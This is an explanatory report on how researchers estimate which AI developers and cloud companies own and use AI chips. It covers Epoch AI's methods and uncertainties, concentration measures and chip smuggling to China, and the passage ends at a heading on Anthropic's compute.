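# Monitoring who controls compute, data and frontier capability among AI developers

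## What is monitored, and for what purpose

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI). How capable each company's models can be depends largely on how much computing power it can get, its training data and its staff. The companies publish little about any of this. Monitoring means regularly gathering information about who holds these resources and what the resulting models can do. Researchers, journalists and some public bodies do this using sales records, company accounts, satellite images, tests and legal filings, and most of their figures are estimates.

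### Compute, data and capability

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. Both take vast amounts of simple arithmetic, which developers do on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). "Compute" usually means the capacity these chips provide. Few companies supply the chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), large American companies, led by Nvidia, do most of the design, and mostly Asian firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea, manufacture them.

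People monitor the compute and data that go into a model and the capability that comes out. Compute gets the most attention, partly because models have consistently gained abilities as developers used more of it in training, and partly because it is the easiest to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for this: outsiders can detect large installations of chips, owners can keep other people from using them, their speed and number can be measured, and the supply chain runs through a handful of firms that observers can watch. A chip in one company's data center also cannot be in another's, so it makes sense to speak of each company's share.

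Observers measure compute in several units, some for an amount of work and others for a rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Lawmakers favour it for reporting thresholds, the levels above which a developer must tell an authority what it is doing. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The capacity of a fleet of chips is a rate, commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a non-profit that estimates who has how many chips, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divides it by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion) and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic,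 Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead. These figures measure theoretical peak performance. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about six days, but a real training run takes longer because no developer keeps every chip at its peak.

Companies often state their computing capacity in gigawatts of electricity. The useful measure is IT power, the electricity drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. It matters which measure a company is using, because a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Since many of these figures are inferred from partial evidence, careful estimators give a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

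Two companies can train on the same text without using it up, so data, unlike compute, has no fixed stock to divide into shares. A company can have data that others cannot get, but outsiders cannot see this from a photograph or a sales record, so they depend on the developer to say what it used.

Measuring a model's capability requires testing it. Testers give models a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, and compare the scores. The results mislead if the test questions were in the training data, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain dangerous AI, adds that benchmarks often miss capabilities that matter. Outsiders usually cannot test an unreleased model. Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges, because an improvement that adds very little training compute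 can change what a model can do.

### Owner, user, place and use

The question of who controls compute can mean who owns the chips, who uses them, where they are, or what they are being used for, and the answers often differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest examples of developers that use compute they don't own. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute the two use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's main providers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic's are Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and CoreWeave. Epoch's ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company, so a ranking by ownership would put both developers close to zero. Yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* roughly estimates that these two and xAI together accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

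Anthropic's lease commitments also far exceed its capital spending. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) calculates from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and have partners house them in dedicated buildings, the first of which opened in 2026, but it is a tenant in those buildings too.

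Google owns a great deal of compute that its lab, Google DeepMind, cannot use, because Google rents it to outside customers or needs it for other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) cites this as a reason not to treat owning compute as the same as using it. Several of the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and in some counts Oracle), also rent computing capacity from others. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers.

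"Use" is also hard to define. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own clouds. Epoch counts the chips running those models as used by Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. It leaves out the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models before 2026, because OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from those sales and did not pay for the chips. Epoch estimates that such choices change a developer's total by around 10 to 25 percent. Arguably the chips should be excluded in both cases, because the developer may be unable to switch that capacity from customers to its own research.

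The location of data centers matters because governments' powers mostly stop at their borders, and because a country that depends on data centers abroad is exposed to price rises, espionage and political pressure. Ownership figures are a poor guide to location. American companies commonly build data centers in other countries, and Epoch's "China" category covers chips sold to companies based there, wherever the chips ended up, but leaves out the computing power those companies rent from foreign cloud providers.

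How a developer uses its chips is the hardest of the four questions to answer from outside. A developer divides its compute among training runs, experiments, inference for its own staff and inference for customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record this split, and says they probably already track most of it closely to control costs. A rise in internal inference relative to customers' use would suggest that AI systems were doing more of the company's research. Outsiders working from spending totals cannot see the split in any detail.

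One pair of data centers illustrates all four answers. SpaceX owns Colossus and Colossus II, which Weinberg and Wayt, in *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*, place in Memphis. In a passage of the filing that Willison (2026) reproduced, SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity across both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. SpaceX does not say in the passage what Anthropic does with its share. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's access to the chips is less secure than an owner's, and neither an ownership figure nor a usage figure would show that.

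### The case for governments doing the measuring

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments should systematically collect their own information about AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, the kind of company the scheme would monitor. They complained that companies released AI products faster than officials could learn about them. Facial recognition, faked video and recommendation systems that drew people towards extremism had all surprised governments, though the underlying techniques had been in development for well over a decade. When officials needed information, they convened experts, which was slow.

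Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is doing so continually so that changes show up. They wanted both applied to AI products already in use and to research still under way. Governments could test products for bias or unreliability, as the US standards agency NIST had done in 2019 with more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Research could be tracked by counting papers by subject, following benchmark scores, and working out from publications how much compute a result had taken. One pilot project Whittlestone and Clark suggested was to monitor what share of talent, compute and data each actor controls, so that policymakers would know whom they needed to regulate and where they could intervene.

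Whittlestone and Clark proposed that government set the objectives and keep the core datasets, and said it could pay universities or companies for the more technical work. The information would help officials decide which research to fund, see where their country lagged behind others, check whether products obeyed the rules, and identify fast-moving areas that needed attention early. They also warned that a measurement office might produce figures that no policymaker had a use for, so they advised starting small, with a named official who needs the information.

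They predicted that if governments did nothing, others would do the monitoring, most likely industry-funded bodies that measured what suited industry. Others have done so, though the most detailed of the chip estimates above come from a non-profit.

The proposal's weak point was access to information. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments prying into companies' intellectual property, so officials would look at published research and at what an ordinary customer could see. This was reasonable while developers still published. In 2023, however, OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with a technical report that left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how the company built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

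*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, used that episode to argue that voluntary publication lets companies decide what to reveal. The study, which a UK government department supported, reviewed seven existing efforts to track AI. They included two annual reports on the state of the field, one from venture capitalists and one from Stanford University, a database of AI accidents, a forecasting website and the European Commission's AI Watch, the only one of the seven run by a public authority. Two dealt directly with compute. The venture capitalists' compute index counted the Nvidia A100 chips in company and public clusters, but it relied on what owners chose to declare and came out irregularly. Epoch's database covered more than 500 models and filled missing values with inferences, but it could not include models nobody had announced. Others depended on volunteers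 or news reports. More generally, the institute worried that such efforts might not last, since small organisations stop publishing when the money or interest runs out.

The institute proposed using powers that only the state has. A government can require developers to report in a standard format, ask cloud companies to share information on compute usage, and receive commercial secrets in confidence. For a first pilot, the institute suggested combining sources officials could already use (financial reports, import duties, export controls, figures that companies volunteer) into regular statistics on compute. It considered compute much easier to monitor than data or talent, but warned that more efficient methods could make it a poorer guide to capability later. It also suggested that companies tell the government before starting a large training run. It repeatedly drew a comparison with the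 inflation rate, which combines thousands of prices into one number that a central bank can act on. Shop prices are public, however, while the terms on which Anthropic rents chips stayed largely private until it wanted to sell shares to the public.

### Who wants the information

Monitoring differs from enforcement-oriented oversight in what happens to a firm after it gives an answer. A statistics office, which does a kind of monitoring, may ask a firm for its turnover, add the figure to thousands of others and publish a total. Nothing happens to the firm whatever the figure is. A tax inspector may ask for the same figure to find out whether the firm has paid what it owes, and acts if it has not. Both kinds of request can be compulsory. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that Britain's Office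 for National Statistics can oblige businesses to answer its surveys. But a firm has a stronger motive to misreport to an inspector, so enforcement relies much more on verification, which means checking a statement by means that do not depend on the honesty of whoever made it. The two activities overlap in practice, and Whittlestone and Clark themselves listed testing whether products conform to regulation among the uses of monitoring.

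Competition authorities want to know whether one company can deny another the resources it needs. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main cloud suppliers, could put their own computing needs first and could learn from its orders how its business works. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that all three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products. An authority deciding whether to allow another such investment needs to know who owns the chips, who uses them and on what terms. Stein and colleagues suggest also collecting figures on model use by industry, which could show that a critical sector depends on a single supplier. Companies are likely to regard those figures as commercially sensitive.

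Security planners need to decide when to restrain AI development. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should be ready to do so before developers build systems that are catastrophically dangerous or can automate AI research. It therefore calls for mandatory domestic reporting of capabilities and chip stockpiles, and for tracking progress abroad. For this purpose, location and capability matter more than who owns the chips.

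Forecasters have to decide how fast they expect AI to progress and whether new evidence should change a predicted date. For this reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that wrote a detailed scenario of rapid AI development, modelled the owners and end users of compute separately. It projected that the world's stock of compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100 equivalents, and that use would become concentrated among the leading developers. An error in estimating who uses the chips would cause an error in the predicted pace of those developers' research.

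People who worry about concentrated power track the same shares over time to see whether anyone outside a few companies can still do serious work at the frontier. The answer helps governments decide, for example, whether to fund computing for universities, as the United States and Britain have begun to do through national AI research resources. Governments that do so must choose between building their own machines and handing out credits for commercial clouds. Credits are quicker to arrange, but they can strengthen the largest cloud companies, which already own most of the chips.

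## Estimating who owns AI chips from sales records

The claim that the largest cloud companies own most AI chips is based mainly on financial reports from the companies that sell them. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are publicly traded, so they must report revenue every quarter, and their executives take analysts' questions about who is buying. Epoch AI uses these reports for two public datasets. AI Chip Sales estimates how many chips each vendor has sold, and AI Chip Owners divides those chips among the buyers.

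### From revenue to chips

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute. Each quarter it reports its data center division's revenue from computing hardware, but it rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data estimates the number of chips from this revenue, which came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It splits the revenue among chip models using executives' remarks about what was selling, then divides each model's revenue by an average price pieced together from press reports and analysts' estimates.

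For example, Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation of chips in late 2024, and they brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch puts the price at $33,000 to $42,000 a chip, so Nvidia sold between 260,000 and 330,000 of them. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, which gives a total of 650,000 to 830,000 H100e for the quarter, with the range due entirely to uncertainty about the price.

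Nvidia has given outsiders one good opportunity to check such results. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. (Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper match is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch adjusted the model after seeing Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that the researchers fixed a bug that had made their prices too high. The fix produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had announced, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the estimate almost back to its earlier value. The Blackwell estimate is a fairer test, and it was about 15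 percent too low.

Google's TPUs need a different approach, since Google designs them for itself and publishes no volumes. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, roughly 65 percent of it from custom processors. Epoch attributes around $12 billion to Google. Converting that revenue into a number of chips requires a price per chip. TPUs have no market price, so Epoch estimates one by adding up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adding Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000. If 60 percent of the selling price is gross profit, the price is $5,000 divided by 0.4, or $12,500. Epoch's central estimate is $12,000.

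The last step is to convert chip counts to H100e. A TPUv7 has a peak speed of roughly 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as about 2.3 H100e. At $12,000 per chip, $1.2 billion buys 100,000 TPUv7s, or about 230,000 H100e. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, in which case the same money would buy 150,000 chips, or about 345,000 H100e.

Epoch also has to guess which versions of the TPU Broadcom was making in each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026 it revised those guesses and its estimates of Broadcom's margins. According to the changelog, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5 percent but their estimated computing power by 36 percent, because Epoch now counted more of them as advanced models.

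Amazon also designs its own chips, called Trainium, but it doesn't buy them through a partner whose accounts reveal how many. Epoch first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, based on the size of two large data centers and assumptions about what share of Amazon's chips they held. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The correction lowered Epoch's estimate by about 730,000 H100e, which is more than many well-known AI companies own. For the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, Epoch mostly chooses among other people's estimates. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Epoch used the SemiAnalysis figure, mainly because SemiAnalysis had published much more detail.

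The H100e unit is based on peak arithmetic speed, which is a fair guide to how useful a chip is for training. Running a model often depends more on memory and on how fast chips can pass data to one another, so two companies with the same number of H100e may be able to serve quite different numbers of customers. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for both factors. On that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold.

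### From chips to owners

Custom chips are easy to assign to owners up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. The rule for TPUs no longer holds because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, and deliveries seem to have begun in early 2026.

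Nvidia's customers are harder to separate. Nvidia regularly states what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, but the group it describes changes. For most of 2025 it reported the share from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026 it reported the share from "hyperscalers", which adds Meta. Epoch divides these totals among the companies using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13 percent, Amazon and Google for 9 percent each, and Oracle for 7 to 8 percent.

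The companies' capital spending can be used as a rough check on estimates of their shares of Nvidia's sales. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's portion of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending much more, presumably on AI. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share. Google's and Amazon's capital spending is less useful as a check because it also includes the companies' own chips and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

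Large buyers also get discounts, so their share of the chips is slightly larger than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. With half the market and a 10 percent discount, that is 0.95/0.9, or about 6 percent more chips per dollar.

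Epoch can estimate the holdings of CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), from its electricity capacity instead of Nvidia's accounts. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 290 megawatts for 197,000 new chips, or 1,472 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and other equipment. In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated that it had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of the year. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion over 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. No other owner's estimate is as well supported.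 The estimate for xAI, 550,000 H100e at the same date, is also based on the capacity of its data centers.

Nearly every number in these calculations is uncertain, so Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a random value for each price, revenue split and buyer's share from a range that the researchers consider plausible, then calculates how many chips each company would own. It repeats this thousands of times. The median result becomes the published estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval covers only the uncertainties that the researchers put into the model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data reports a mistake from April that the interval could not have covered. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5 percent.

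Epoch warns that the intervals for two companies can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, and that company A bought 20 to 22 percent of them and company B 16 to 18 percent. A then owns between 2.0 and 3.1 million and B between 1.6 and 2.5 million. These ranges overlap, but A owns more than B whatever the total is, because a higher or lower total changes both companies' holdings in the same direction. Overlap is a real reason for doubt when the errors are separate. The estimate for Google depends mostly on how many TPUs Broadcom made and the estimate for Microsoft on how many chips Nvidia sold, and Epoch could be wrong about one and right about the other.

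### The shares at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, vendors had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, more than half of them that year. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. It first put these shares at about two-thirds and 60 percent. Removing the extra Oracle chips from the world total would account for the difference.

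Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google was the largest owner, with around 5 million H100 equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these were TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google would look much smaller in a ranking by purchases from Nvidia, where Microsoft led by a wide margin. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent of the world's total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

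The sales data are more recent than the ownership shares. According to Epoch, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the quarter before. Across all vendors, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, vendors sold some 16 million H100 equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in all the years before. The ownership shares for the end of 2025 may still be roughly right, but they cover only a little over half of the computing power sold by September 2026.

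### Chips that the records miss or misplace

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The sales total includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, but they are counted under the wrong owner. Most are in the "Other" category, since they tend to pass through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Epoch began to show them separately at the end of April 2026.

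Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the upper end, smugglers would have supplied more of China's compute than legal imports and domestic factories combined.

The researchers estimated the volume in two ways. For one, they collected indictments and press investigations in which chips had disappeared or turned up in China, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100e. In one of the largest cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established where the rest went. The researchers discounted the total for allegations that may prove false, then scaled it up for undetected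 smuggling. Their central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but they allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Reporters had found 70 to 100 dealers offering banned chips, some of whom described orders of hundreds or thousands. The estimate multiplies the number of dealers by plausible sales per dealer and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000. The two medians are close, but the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the agreement may be partly luck. An earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at 140,000 chips,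 with a plausible range of 20,000 to 800,000.

According to customs records cited on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Using customs data from many countries, Epoch also estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. That is about twice the share that Chinese companies own on paper, and fairly close to their share once smuggled chips are included.

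The "Other" category is large even without the smuggled chips. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch doesn't list separately, and neoclouds may hold most of it. Nvidia attributes 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States promote. Companies usually own these projects, and some of those companies are neoclouds, so the categories overlap. A few owners in this group have published figures, including Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Epoch also leaves out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute.

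Joint ownership is a smaller problem, but it will probably grow. Outside investors own part of Colossus II, but Epoch credits all of it to xAI for simplicity. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will also have outside co-owners. Epoch says it attributes ownership informally, and advises against using its figures to value a company's assets. The figures are still adequate for identifying which company decides how to use the chips, but not for identifying who could seize them if a loan went unpaid.

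Finally, chips appear in sales records before they are running. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and the owner has to install it in a building with enough power. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave took about three months to get purchased chips running in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave has strong reasons to hurry, because idle chips cost it billions.

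The delay has a large effect because sales are growing fast. At the growth rate given above, vendors sold about 3.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and nearly 3 million in the quarter before. If chips typically take three to six months to start running, then between 13 and 17 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of the year. Owners have probably retired some of the oldest chips, so 12 to 16 million is a reasonable guess. The delay also distorts comparisons between companies, because Epoch's figure for xAI mostly counts chips that were already running, while its figures for the hyperscalers include chips that were not.

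### Measuring concentration

A list of shares does not say how concentrated ownership is overall. Economists usually answer that with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is the fraction that owner *i* holds. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A single owner would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here 3.3. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

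An unidentified group like Epoch's "Other" can make the index misleading. Suppose nobody knew who held the 40 percent in the same example. A careful analyst would leave that share out of the sum, which amounts to assuming it belongs to many tiny owners, and would report 1,400 when the true figure was 3,000.

Epoch's shares are enough to calculate a lower bound on the concentration of chip ownership, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the owners' percentage shares. Google's 25 percent contributes 625. The other four hyperscalers together hold 46 percent, which would contribute another 529 if split equally and more if split unequally. The index is therefore at least about 1,150, the same concentration as if fewer than nine owners held equal shares.

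Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for many stages of the AI supply chain, using figures available in July 2026. The results for cloud services and AI models differ a great deal:

| What the shares measure | Source of the shares | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' revenue, 2025 | Market research | 1,410 | 7 companies |
| Use of models, July 2026 | One online platform | about 1,150 | 9 companies |
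| Models released, 2025, by developer | Epoch's model database | about 490 | 20 developers |
| Models released, 2026 to July, by country | Epoch's model database | about 5,540 | 2 countries |

The cloud revenue figure is the most relevant to who owns chips, and Akimitsu uses it as a stand-in for computing capacity. The three largest companies took 63 percent of that revenue. But cloud revenue includes ordinary hosting unrelated to AI, and it excludes the chips that Google and Meta keep for their own products. It measures how much choice customers have when renting computers.

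The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. No company had more than 19 percent of the activity on it. People who want a single model have little reason to use OpenRouter, so its customers probably spread their use more widely than most AI users do. Chinese models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity, a share that is unlikely to reflect worldwide use.

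The index for model production is low because it counts every release equally, regardless of capability. Epoch's database listed 164 frontier models in 2025. A score of 490 means that many organisations could still train a large model, but it doesn't measure how many could train one as capable as the leaders' models. The same releases are far more concentrated when grouped by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000 for 2025. The higher figure for 2026 is based on only 23 models.

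The highest scores in Akimitsu's paper are further up the supply chain. Advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's processor to its memory, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Google, Amazon and Nvidia design competing chips, but all depend on TSMC to make them. The index for chip ownership leaves out this shared dependence and the financial ties between owners and users. It counts Google and Amazon as two independent owners, although both have invested in Anthropic and rent it chips.

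## Estimating how much compute each developer uses

Counting chips by owner reveals little about how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they own almost none of the chips they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much compute five developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, including rented chips that were idle. Three of the five are labs inside larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

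| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a partly guessed share of them |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a largely guessed share of them |
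| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about two data centers |

SpaceXAI's interval lies entirely below those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All the other pairs of intervals overlap, but some of those companies can still be ranked with fair confidence. If the errors in the estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 90 percent chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, but only about a 60 percent chance that it had more than Google DeepMind. Epoch calls Anthropic "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", which is more confident than this calculation justifies, but it also has other evidence, including OpenAI's greater success in raising money. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind came first, or whether Anthropic had more compute than Meta's lab.

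### From OpenAI's gigawatts to a number of chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. The 2025 figure was an estimate when OpenAI released it.

OpenAI did not say whether it meant IT power or the power of whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance it meant IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote that figure. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. At a factor of 1.7, OpenAI would have had only about a million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's total, which it thinks is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. Its central estimate of the IT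 power is 1,950 megawatts.

The next step is to estimate how many chips that power could run. An H100 draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power. Epoch adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 1,453 watts. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s, so the estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips.

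OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had sold outside China a few weeks or months earlier. This is reasonable because OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia and reportedly rents on long contracts, so old chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive. Under this assumption, OpenAI had about 148 Hopper-generation chips, such as the H100, for every 100 Blackwells by the end of 2025. Those 248 chips count as 401 H100e and draw about 424 kilowatts, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. The full calculation also includes some older A100 chips, which do much less work per watt, and its median is 1.74 million H100e.

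The same method gives 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023 and 386,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because the newer chips did more computing per watt.

### Checking OpenAI against its bills

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because its fleet was growing, its annual rate of spending by the end of 2025 must have been above that year's total, at about $24 billion if the growth was smooth. Dividing that rate by the hourly price of a rented chip and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of chips. Using a range of prices and growth paths, Epoch gets a median of 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If growth was smooth, that median implies a rental price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

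The two medians differ by only 6 percent, which is closer than the precision of either method would suggest. One method uses power and server specifications and the other uses reported spending and rental prices, so their inputs are mostly separate. A large error in one, such as a factor of two, would probably have made them disagree. But both rely on OpenAI's numbers, and the comparison doesn't show what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. If it meant the power used by whole buildings, the true figure would be between 1.0 and 1.6 million H100e, and most of that range also falls within the interval estimated from spending.

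The two methods differ more for the end of 2024. The estimate from spending is 506,000 H100e (interval 297,000 to 773,000), and the estimate from power is 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). The intervals overlap, so the estimates are consistent, but the gap suggests that the close match a year later was partly luck. Epoch prefers the power figures because they describe a particular date, whereas converting a year's spending into a December rate requires an assumption about how spending grew during the year. However, rounding affects the 2024 power figure more, since 50 megawatts is 8 percent of the 0.6 GW for 2024 and less than 3 percent of the 1.9 GW a year later.

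Nvidia said in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI usually describes itself, accounted for a "meaningful" amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's estimated fleet is about 13 percent of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by then. That share is consistent with Nvidia's statement, but Nvidia did not say what it considers meaningful.

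### Anthropic, as estimated by a rival

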